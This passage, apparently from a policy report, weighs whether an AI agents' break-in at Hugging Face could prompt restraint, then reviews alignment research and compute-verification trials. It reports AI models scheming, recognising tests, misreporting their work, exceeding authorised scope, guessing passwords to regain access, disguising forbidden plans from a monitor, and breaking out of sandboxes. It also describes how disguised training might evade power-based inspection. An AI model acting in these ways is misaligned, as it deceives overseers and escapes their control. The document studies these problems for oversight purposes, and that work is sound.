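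Many called the attack a warning shot, including OpenAI, Cotra and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The phrase assumes that worse will follow, which is the question in dispute. The observed event was that about 700 agents broke into a company's servers. Somebody who holds the bad-test view can accept every fact in the METR report without concluding that the attack warns of a catastrophe. Anyone keeping a record of evidence should describe the event in neutral words and put the interpretation in a separate column.

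The phrase can also suit the company responsible, because a warning about powerful AI sounds better than a security failure at one firm. Lawfare points out that OpenAI's first disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had paused training afterwards, and Astral Codex Ten argues that no company would invent an incident that made it do that. Both points can be true, because a company can describe a real and damaging failure in the most flattering way available.

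### What it takes for an incident to bring restraint

People who want a limit on frontier AI sometimes expect a frightening incident to persuade governments. Many conditions would have to be met for that to happen. The table lists eight, with an assessment of how far the Hugging Face attack met each one.

| Condition | What it requires | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | An event of this kind actually happens | Yes |
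| Timely | It comes while governments can still prevent something worse | Unclear |
| Visceral | People feel it as well as understand it | Partly |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to be a shared moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what the audience believed | For the public more than for specialists |
| Attributed to AI | The audience blames AI, and not only the people who used it | Mostly |
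| Causing backlash | People want less AI development, and not more AI for defence | Partly |
| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready | For weak regimes, yes; for a verified limit, not yet |

Whether the response was timely depends on which forecast is right. If Cotra's forecast of February 2027 is right, governments had about seven months from the first disclosure, much less time than the ozone negotiators needed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments still have decades.

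The early coverage was alarming. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* notes that The Wall Street Journal called the attack "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and the Associated Press brought up *The Terminator*. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". But nobody lost power, money or medical care, so most people had no direct experience of the attack. A cyberattack that emptied petrol stations for a week would be much harder to forget, even if it involved less capable AI.

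Attribution was easier than it would be for most AI disasters, because OpenAI confessed. If someone used a chatbot to help design a virus, investigators might never prove it. Even here, some people blamed the company instead of the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes experts who thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming its AI. Someone who agrees with them will want the company to pay damages and may see no reason to cap anyone's training runs.

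The attack also led to demands for more AI. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked for $100 million to help its users build cyber defences with the best open and closed models. OpenAI promised much more computing power for systems that monitor its agents. These are reasonable responses to the threat of hacking, but they don't restrain AI development. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, did call for the industry to slow down or pause. He doubts it would do so unless the law clearly made companies liable for the harm they cause, so he argues for ordinary law as well as restraint.

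The most important missing condition for a verified limit is probably a workable response. MIRI had a draft treaty ready, but no government that signed it in August could have been confident of detecting violations. A hotline or a reporting rule needs much less preparation.

### The argument from the pandemic

Covid-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people and should have been an ideal warning about dangerous biology. In gain-of-function research, virologists make viruses more transmissible or more deadly to study them. Governments fund much of this work and few companies depend on it, so governments could stop it with little economic loss. Yet by 2022 the world was nowhere near a global ban on it. In the United States, a large spending bill no longer included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness.

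Pessimists conclude that governments will not respond well to a warning about AI either. A limit on AI would face opposition from an enormous industry, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract than the argument that a virus could. If governments couldn't manage the easier problem after millions of deaths, pessimists argue, a hacked website won't get them to manage the harder one. They therefore think that advocates of a policy shouldn't count on an incident to get it adopted.

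The pandemic is only one case, though. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of September 2001. They also spent heavily on the year 2000 computer bug before it had hurt anyone, and the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The pandemic may also be a poor guide because its origin, unlike that of the Hugging Face attack, is still disputed. Someone who believes the virus came from an animal market has no particular reason to restrict laboratories. The US government did move to restrict funding for the riskiest virus experiments in 2025, so part of the response to the pandemic was slow rather than absent.

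Others reply that a crisis creates a short period in which governments will accept proposals they had ignored. A proposal that is already drafted and has respected supporters tends to get through. This fits the ozone case, in which governments already had a forum for negotiation. It also explains why a crisis can lead to poor policy, since the proposal that is ready may just be the easiest one.

The pessimists think an incident is not enough, and so do the people who talk about windows, who want years of preparation beforehand. The two groups disagree about whether an incident adds much once the preparation is done. The second half of 2026 offers some evidence, mostly about companies.

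### What followed the attack, and what it caused

OpenAI isolated the research model behind most of the attack, postponed its main training runs that used reinforcement learning (training by reward), and promised to isolate its tests more strictly. It said it was strengthening these safeguards "in response to this incident and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model". The delay is real restraint, but the company was still preparing its next model.

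OpenAI had published in advance what evidence would make it change course. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that under the company's safety framework, a model counts as a critical risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model, but only until it had specified suitable safeguards. Some safety experts said that the attack showed its models had reached this level. The agents had exploited unknown flaws without help, but it is debatable whether they had done so in "many" critical systems. Publishing the condition was better than having none, but its wording left OpenAI a lot of room to decide whether it had been met.

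The AI employees' open letter to the US government, described earlier, came out within weeks. Astral Codex Ten lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories, along with five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Amodei signed after publication, and OpenAI's official Twitter account appeared to endorse the letter.

Signing the letter was easy and committed nobody to anything. Its value is in what the signatories learned about each other. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thinks each company believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its competitors would carry on. If every company would stop provided the others did, they need to know this about each other, and the letter helped them learn it. He adds that the problem is much harder between the United States and China, since nobody knows whether Chinese companies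 feel the same way. Stratechery, a business newsletter, called Amodei's later proposal to pace the frontier unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of AI.

Government action was more modest. In September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Trump's speech in Shenzhen in November showed that the administration still opposed global regulation. So far, the attack has at most brought the United States closer to weak regimes. This is roughly what the pessimists would predict, but five months is a short trial, and nearly all the past treaties discussed above took longer than that.

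All of these things happened after the attack, but the attack did not necessarily cause them. The evidence that it did is strongest for OpenAI's own measures. The company says it delayed training because of the attack, the delay was costly, and the new safeguards address exactly what went wrong. Another explanation for the delay, such as a planned break to rearrange hardware, would not account for the stricter sandboxes.

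The attack's link to the employees' letter is weaker. The letter concerns the automation of AI research, and its request doesn't depend on agents having hacked anyone. Collecting more than a thousand signatures also takes some organising. The attack may have made people readier to sign a letter that its organisers would have circulated anyway. Amodei's other reason for changing his mind, the recent acceleration of AI, might have persuaded him without the attack.

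The causes of changes in government policy are even harder to separate. By the time the letter came out, people already expected the United States and China to start talks on AI in September, so the letter can't have prompted the talks. Lawfare mentions an argument, made soon after the attack, that American export controls were already working as a kill switch for frontier models. If so, Washington had begun to intervene in AI development for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. The White House accord followed the attack, the letter, Amodei's essay and months of rapid progress in AI, and any of these could have contributed.

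Three questions help show whether an incident led to a policy measure. Was the measure planned before the incident? Does it address what went wrong? Did governments that paid less attention to the incident do the same thing? A law requiring companies to report when their agents escape, introduced in August by a legislator who had never worked on AI, would be good evidence that the incident had an effect. A general promise to manage AI responsibly would be poor evidence, because governments also make such promises in years without a major incident.

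Opinion polls have the same difficulty, since support for regulation may rise after an incident for other reasons. Researchers could avoid this with a survey experiment. They would show a random half of respondents a factual account of the Hugging Face attack and the other half an unrelated technology story, then ask everyone whether they support particular agreements. Any sizeable difference between the groups would be due to the account. Researchers should ask separately about a hotline, shared testing and a cap on training, because a respondent could want the first and reject the last, and they should ask again after three months in case the effect fades. Even a large and lasting effect would only show that reading about the attack changes what people tell pollsters. Public support may also not be enough to get an agreement ratified, since the US Senate has rejected a popular treaty before.

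## Reading results from alignment research

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to isolate its agents more strictly. Isolation limits what an agent can reach, while alignment research tries to change what it attempts to do. If researchers could reliably get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, the claim that unrestrained development is dangerous enough to justify a limit would be much weaker, though not baseless, because criminals could still misuse an obedient system. OpenAI also argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible for humans to control if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

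### Results that would matter

The case for binding limits would be much weaker if researchers had an alignment method that kept working as models became more capable, and had checked it with a test that a misaligned model would fail. A method that works on one model may not work on a more capable one, and passing a test isn't evidence of alignment if misaligned models pass it too.

Researchers can check a test by planting the problem it is meant to detect. They could train several models to pursue a hidden goal, mix them with ordinary models and give them all to a team that doesn't know which are which. If the team found nearly all the planted goals, and kept finding them as the models got larger, then finding no hidden goal in a new model would be strong evidence that it had none. Even then, a planted goal might be easier to find than one that emerged by accident.

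The case for limits would be stronger if failures persisted after the training meant to remove them, or if that training only made them harder to detect. A drop in measured misbehaviour can't rule out the second possibility on its own, because the measured rate can also fall when a model gets better at hiding its deception.

### How much a passed test is worth

Passing an alignment test is much weaker evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model could recognise the test and behave well during it. The more often a misaligned model would recognise the test, the weaker the evidence is.

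Suppose an aligned model passes 95% of the time, while a misaligned model passes every test it recognises and 20% of the rest. If *r* is the share it recognises, then:

ratio for a pass = 0.95 / (0.2 + 0.8*r*)

The table applies this to someone who starts out 70% confident that a model is aligned.

| Share of tests a misaligned model recognises | Its pass rate | Ratio for a pass | Her confidence after a pass | Her confidence after a failure |
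|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.75 | 92% | 13% |
| 25% | 40% | 2.4 | 85% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.6 | 79% | 23% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.2 | 73% | 37% |

In the bottom row, a pass barely changes her estimate, but a failure still lowers it from 70% to 37%. Bad results therefore usually deserve more weight than good ones when models can recognise tests.

Running more tests adds less evidence than the number of passes suggests, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. Nine passes at the bottom row's ratio would be worth about as much as one pass on a test that no model could recognise, but only if the nine were independent, which is unlikely.

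Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may break rules it would otherwise follow, much as people do in video games. British government testers raised this possibility about their own alarming results for GPT-6 Astra, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

This is less comforting than it sounds, because a model can be wrong about whether its environment is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

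### Training models not to scheme

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce it, made with Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of deception. The two organisations counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short list of principles before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception.

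The researchers tested the trained models in more than 180 environments, built by different people using different methods so that the models could not pass just by repeating what they had practised. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some rare, serious failures remained.

The trained models also recognised tests more often. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. So some of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they suspect someone is watching.

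A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement test awareness could explain. Suppose that the original o3 never recognised a test, and that the trained version behaves perfectly whenever it does. Awareness could then explain the whole improvement only if the trained version recognised about 97% of the tests. If it recognised 80%, it would act covertly in 2% of the rest, still far below the original's 13%. So unless the model recognised nearly every test, the training probably did reduce scheming, though the reduction could be much smaller than thirtyfold.

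OpenAI also tested the trained models on conversations that resemble real use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller. Perhaps much of the benefit disappears outside obvious tests, or perhaps principles against scheming do little about everyday false claims.

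Apollo led the evaluations and most of the analysis, while OpenAI led most of the training. This is better than a company evaluating its own work, but Apollo depended on OpenAI for access to the models' hidden reasoning, and OpenAI limited that access and granted it only for the project. Outsiders could try the method on open-weight models, but they would need OpenAI's help to repeat the experiment on o3.

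The study found that ordinary capability training also made models more aware of tests, so this problem will probably grow. The researchers could study it only because they could read the models' reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. This is more direct support for shared standards than for a compute cap, since a standard could require readable reasoning at any level of compute.

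### AI systems as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do some alignment research. They chose ten common failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals).

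For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and use it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks without showing the agent any test questions. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

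The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they hadn't known about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests fixing one visible symptom is much easier than fixing the underlying behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human idea both improved safety and preserved the model's abilities.

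This comparison favors the agents. They could look at a score and try again, while the humans had one attempt. Each winner was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. In a more informative experiment, they gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Current agents apparently don't need an experienced researcher to point them at a promising fix, at least when someone has already defined the problem and built the benchmarks.

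The debate about limits depends more on whether the methods would work on frontier models. Most of the experiments used models with about two to seven billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The most relevant trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. As far as this audit could measure, a weaker system had largely aligned a stronger one. But the gap between the two models was small, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

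Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can only work on failures that people already know how to measure, so the agents would have nothing to improve if a failure were new or rare. They also say they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They worry that harder failures will appear only in work that lasts for days, which would make experiments slow and could leave alignment improving more slowly than capability.

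A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods reported in the paper came from cheating. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have failed to recognise some of the cheating, and the true rate could be higher.

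Chen and Kirchner were both affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model that did so well. Much of the study is easy to check, though nobody outside the company can repeat the trial on the early version of Opus 4.8. The code is public, the small models are open-weight, and an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so repeating the work on one failure would take less than $1,000 in agent fees, plus the cost of the chips. A successful repeat by a team with no ties to Anthropic would be stronger evidence than another success by Anthropic.

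### Better scores and a worse rating

Companies publish a system card with a major new model to describe its abilities and the tests they ran on it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment as "very low" and said that Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on its automated audit.

In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, Anthropic caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. One early version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Opus 5 also showed elevated awareness of being tested, though less than some other recent models. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions, partly because it had built some tests from real work sessions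 and its own code.

Six days later, Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins described above. By the time its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best scores of any model on the same audit, but the model's *System Card* (2026) kept the rating at "low".

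The audit scores improved over the summer while the risk rating got worse. This is reasonable if the incidents revealed behaviour that the audits were poor at finding. Anthropic has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, so a good score in September should mean more than the same score in July. Its search for further incidents is also somewhat reassuring. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth break-in, but a later one covered 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

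Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Opus 5. Two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, also tested Opus 5.5 before release. Outsiders have criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's system cards as well as the tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that earlier model's card thorough and honest but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. The post doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

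A "low" rating for today's models may be weak evidence about future ones. The September ratings rest on the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which starts from the claim that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. That is a good reason to release a current model, but it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognize tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, so the risk is rising. Anthropic's ratings have at least moved in the direction he expects. Someone deciding whether to support a limit on future models would learn more from evidence that alignment keeps up with capability than from several more "low" ratings.

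### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

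Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A user wants an agent to work around a broken link but not an access restriction, and training that rewards persistence may encourage both.

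The failed tests are fairly strong evidence of a real problem, because OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to want the model to pass. They show that alignment did not automatically carry over from one model to its successor, which supports the case for limits. Sceptics can answer that the company found the fault before release and cancelled the launch without any treaty. Both points are right, but a single cancelled release doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

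OpenAI will keep the same underlying model, look for the cause of the deceptive behaviour and use training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If a later version passes the tests that Astra failed, outsiders should ask whether OpenAI also used new ones. Passing only the old tests would be weak evidence because, as Christiano warns, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. It would be much more convincing if the new version stayed within its scope on tasks that outsiders wrote after its training and kept secret until the test.

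### Why progress can support a slowdown

A success in alignment research seems to support the case against a limit, because it suggests that ordinary work can solve the problem. But it can also support the case for a slowdown, because it suggests that researchers would make good use of the extra time.

Suppose dangerous systems will arrive in three years, and a two-year pause would delay them until year five. If alignment takes two more years, the pause is unnecessary. If it takes four, the pause allows enough time to finish it. If it takes twenty, a two-year pause achieves little, and only a very long ban would help. So a result that lowered someone's estimate from twenty years to four should make them favor a short pause more and an indefinite ban less, while one that lowered it from four years to two should make them doubt that any pause is necessary.

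This helps explain why two people can read the study by Chen and colleagues and reach opposite conclusions. Someone at MIRI who expected alignment to take decades might start to think a pause of a few years would be enough. Someone who already expected it to take four years might decide the work can be finished in time. They could make their disagreement much clearer by writing down how long they think the work will take and how much each result has changed that estimate.

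The case for a pause also depends on which part of alignment research is slow. The agents usually needed hours to improve on known failures, and a long pause would be hard to justify just to gain a few more hours for that work. A pause would be more useful for discovering failures that nobody has measured yet, or for watching how models behave over weeks of work.

A compute cap need not stop alignment research, although the risk that it might is one objection to a pause. At the speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes for a similar chip, half an hour of training uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. The draft's ceiling for further training of an existing model is more than 50,000 times higher. Researchers could therefore continue experiments like these under a very strict cap, as long as governments let them keep using agents as capable as Opus 4.8.

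## Judging a demonstration that compliance can be verified

A government that accepted a compute cap would want to know whether its rivals were keeping to theirs. Martin and Kelly think outsiders could find out, while McBride and Thierer doubt it. Both views are partly predictions about engineering, so trials can test them. But a headline that verification "works" could refer to anything from a diagram to a system that has withstood a year of attempts to fool it.

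### What inspectors have to find out

Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips in ten data centres. Inspectors need to know how many chips it has, where they are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is running a hidden project elsewhere. Answering most of these questions well isn't enough. Inspectors in Iraq checked the declared nuclear material competently but missed the weapons programme.

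*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that a model came from the training run its owner describes and that it has the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, they have to account for all the computing time on known chips and rule out hidden data centres.

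A demonstration has to be judged against a particular rule, because a method could satisfy everything in Baker and colleagues' report and still be unable to verify compliance with MIRI's draft treaty. The report considers rules about thousands of chips running for months, while the treaty covers clusters as small as 17 chips.

### How the methods work

Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Presumably, inspectors and whistleblowers provide oversight, repeating a declared computation provides proof, and special chips and sensors are infrastructure. Baker and colleagues list six layers: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could verify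 compliance alone if fully developed, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

**Declarations and inspections.** A state lists its chips and data centres. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unseen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. To check that the list is complete, inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory. This is feasible because few companies are involved. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need.

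Governments can gather intelligence from satellite images, electricity records, intercepted messages and conversations with employees. A secret training project needs engineers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

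**Chip-based mechanisms.** A secure processor in or beside an AI chip records what the chip does and signs the record with a secret key. It can also help locate the chip by answering messages from servers around the world, because a very quick reply can only have come from nearby. Anyone who extracted the key could fake both the records and the replies. Governments would also worry that a rival had built a back door into the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ.

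**Monitoring data-centre traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes hashes of the passing data, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator can watch a copy of everything the inspectors receive to check that no secrets leak. The device would not stop a secret computation inside the data centre, but it should make the results hard to get out.

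Inspectors could also restrict traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions but not for joining a large training run.

**Re-running samples.** The operator logs every job its chips run. Inspectors pick entries at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match and the logged jobs fill nearly all the available hours, too little time is left for a forbidden run. But AI chips often give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation, so a mismatch may be innocent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes reporting enough extra information about a model's answers to make an exact match possible, which would make the check pass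 or fail.

### A scale for demonstrations

1. **Written design.** Someone has explained how the method would work.
2. **Laboratory prototype.** It works on real equipment, against tricks that its designers chose.
3. **Test against a determined adversary.** A skilled independent team that knows the design tries to beat it, and changes tactics when it fails.
4. **Pilot between parties that distrust each other.** Each side checks the other's equipment and both accept the results, as in the Soviet-American nuclear experiment of 1988.
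5. **Full-scale operation.** The method runs for months in large data centres doing ordinary commercial work.

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for judging whether a method works, because designers can test only the tricks they have thought of.

### What the trials have found

Most of the published results concern electricity use. A chip draws power in different patterns when training a model and when answering users' questions, so a meter might show which it is doing.

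In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect hidden training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and power draw. Their program was right about 98% of the time on average across twenty ways of disguising training, but it caught the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. The operator's own software reports these readings, so a cheating operator could also falsify them.

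Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to their program. They then tried four ways of disguising training. The program caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but they wrote it after seeing the disguise, so the result is weak evidence that the program would catch a new one. Cheating this way also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

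Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a program only on permitted work and had it flag anything else, so nobody had to guess in advance how forbidden training would be disguised. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

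Catching 188 out of 188 would normally imply a true detection rate above 98%. But all the episodes used the same kind of disguise on one chip on one day, the model was tiny, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. He also found a serious weakness. The program depends on recordings of permitted work made on the operator's own chip, and if the operator slips some training into those recordings, the program can miss hidden training while appearing to work perfectly. Kimpson calls this a silent failure. If the recordings merely leave out a permitted activity, the alarm usually goes off constantly, so inspectors know that something is wrong. Inspectors can expose some silent failures, but not all, by running known training and checking that the alarm sounds.

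Both H200 experiments used a chip hosted by Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification equipment, and Kimpson adapted his measurements from Gargiulo and Kulp's, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested in simulation whether such a meter could reveal training. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with 1% false alarms. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to roughly two to four times as much.

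Two companies are trying to build more complete systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is working with a government-funded research institute to fit monitoring equipment to 16 H100s that do real work, according to *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be published even if they are bad. This is the right way to reach level 3, though Lucid says the result won't be good enough for a treaty.

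| Project | What it checks | Result so far | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya and colleagues | Traffic in and out of a data centre | Design only | 1 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs, in simulation | Between 1 and 2 |
| Rahman and Tajdari | A chip's own readings | 98% on average, 43% for the hardest disguise | 2 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy, 48–88% for the hardest disguise before the extra rule | 2 |
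| Kimpson | Current to one chip | At least 99.9% of training flagged, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | 2 |
| Amodo | Re-running of declared work | Under construction | Aiming for 2 |
| Lucid Computing | Location, use and loaded model of 16 chips | None published | Aiming for 3 |

None of these projects has passed level 2. Lucid reports that Amodo, in its own review of the field, rates the basic algorithms as well advanced but the security of the equipment and the inspection of sites as "not on track". Attack testing of systems that re-run declared work has not started.

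### How much a random sample can find

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a country has diverted 0.5% of its declared chips to a secret project, each chip they pick at random has a 99.5% chance of being innocent. The chance that a sample of 600 contains at least one diverted chip is:

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

For large stocks, the sample size needed hardly depends on how many chips the country has. A sample of 600 works about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

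The sample must be random, though. If the operator can guess which racks the inspectors will visit, or can move chips between visits, 600 checks may find nothing. The inspectors must also notice when a chip they check has been diverted. If they notice only half the time, perhaps because someone has left a convincing dummy in its place, the probability of detecting the diversion falls from 95% to 78%.

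The frequency of inspections also matters. In a stock of 100,000 H100s, 0.5% is 500 chips, which could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days at full speed. A country inspected once a month could start the run after one visit and finish before the next. With only 50 diverted chips, the run would take about 230 days. One sample of 600 chips would have a 26% chance of finding a diverted chip, but seven monthly samples would have an 88% chance.

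Measuring total computation from outside is less precise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that every operation uses energy, so total energy use limits total computation. Lucid's target is to estimate compute from power to within 10%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the output of 10,000 chips. If a cheat could keep the estimate consistently too low by that much, the hidden computation could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Power readings would therefore need support from other methods.

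### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that one of 200 data centres is cheating. A detector catches cheats 95% of the time and wrongly accuses honest sites 2% of the time. On average, each round of checks produces 0.95 true alarms and 199 × 0.02 = 3.98 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 3.98) ≈ 19%

Only about one alarm in five is real, even though the detector sounds excellent. If nobody is cheating, it still wrongly flags about four sites per round.

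A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. If inspectors followed up every alarm with a different method that had the same error rates, about 92% of the sites that failed both checks would be cheating. The chance of catching the cheat would fall slightly, to 90%. This is the best argument for several layers of verification, though it would not apply to two power meters that make the same mistakes.

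False alarms grow with the number of chips. Kimpson's result of one false alarm in 8.8 hours is good for a single H200, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to combine the readings or wait for a longer pattern, and nobody has yet shown how many cheats it would then miss.

Verification also requires working out what caused each alarm, so a demonstration that reports only its detection rate is incomplete. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, calls finding the cause the attribution problem. An alarm might come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will collapse if governments treat every alarm as a violation, but cheating will go unpunished if they accept every excuse. The draft recommends agreeing beforehand on a series of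 increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a definite answer.

### Hidden data centres

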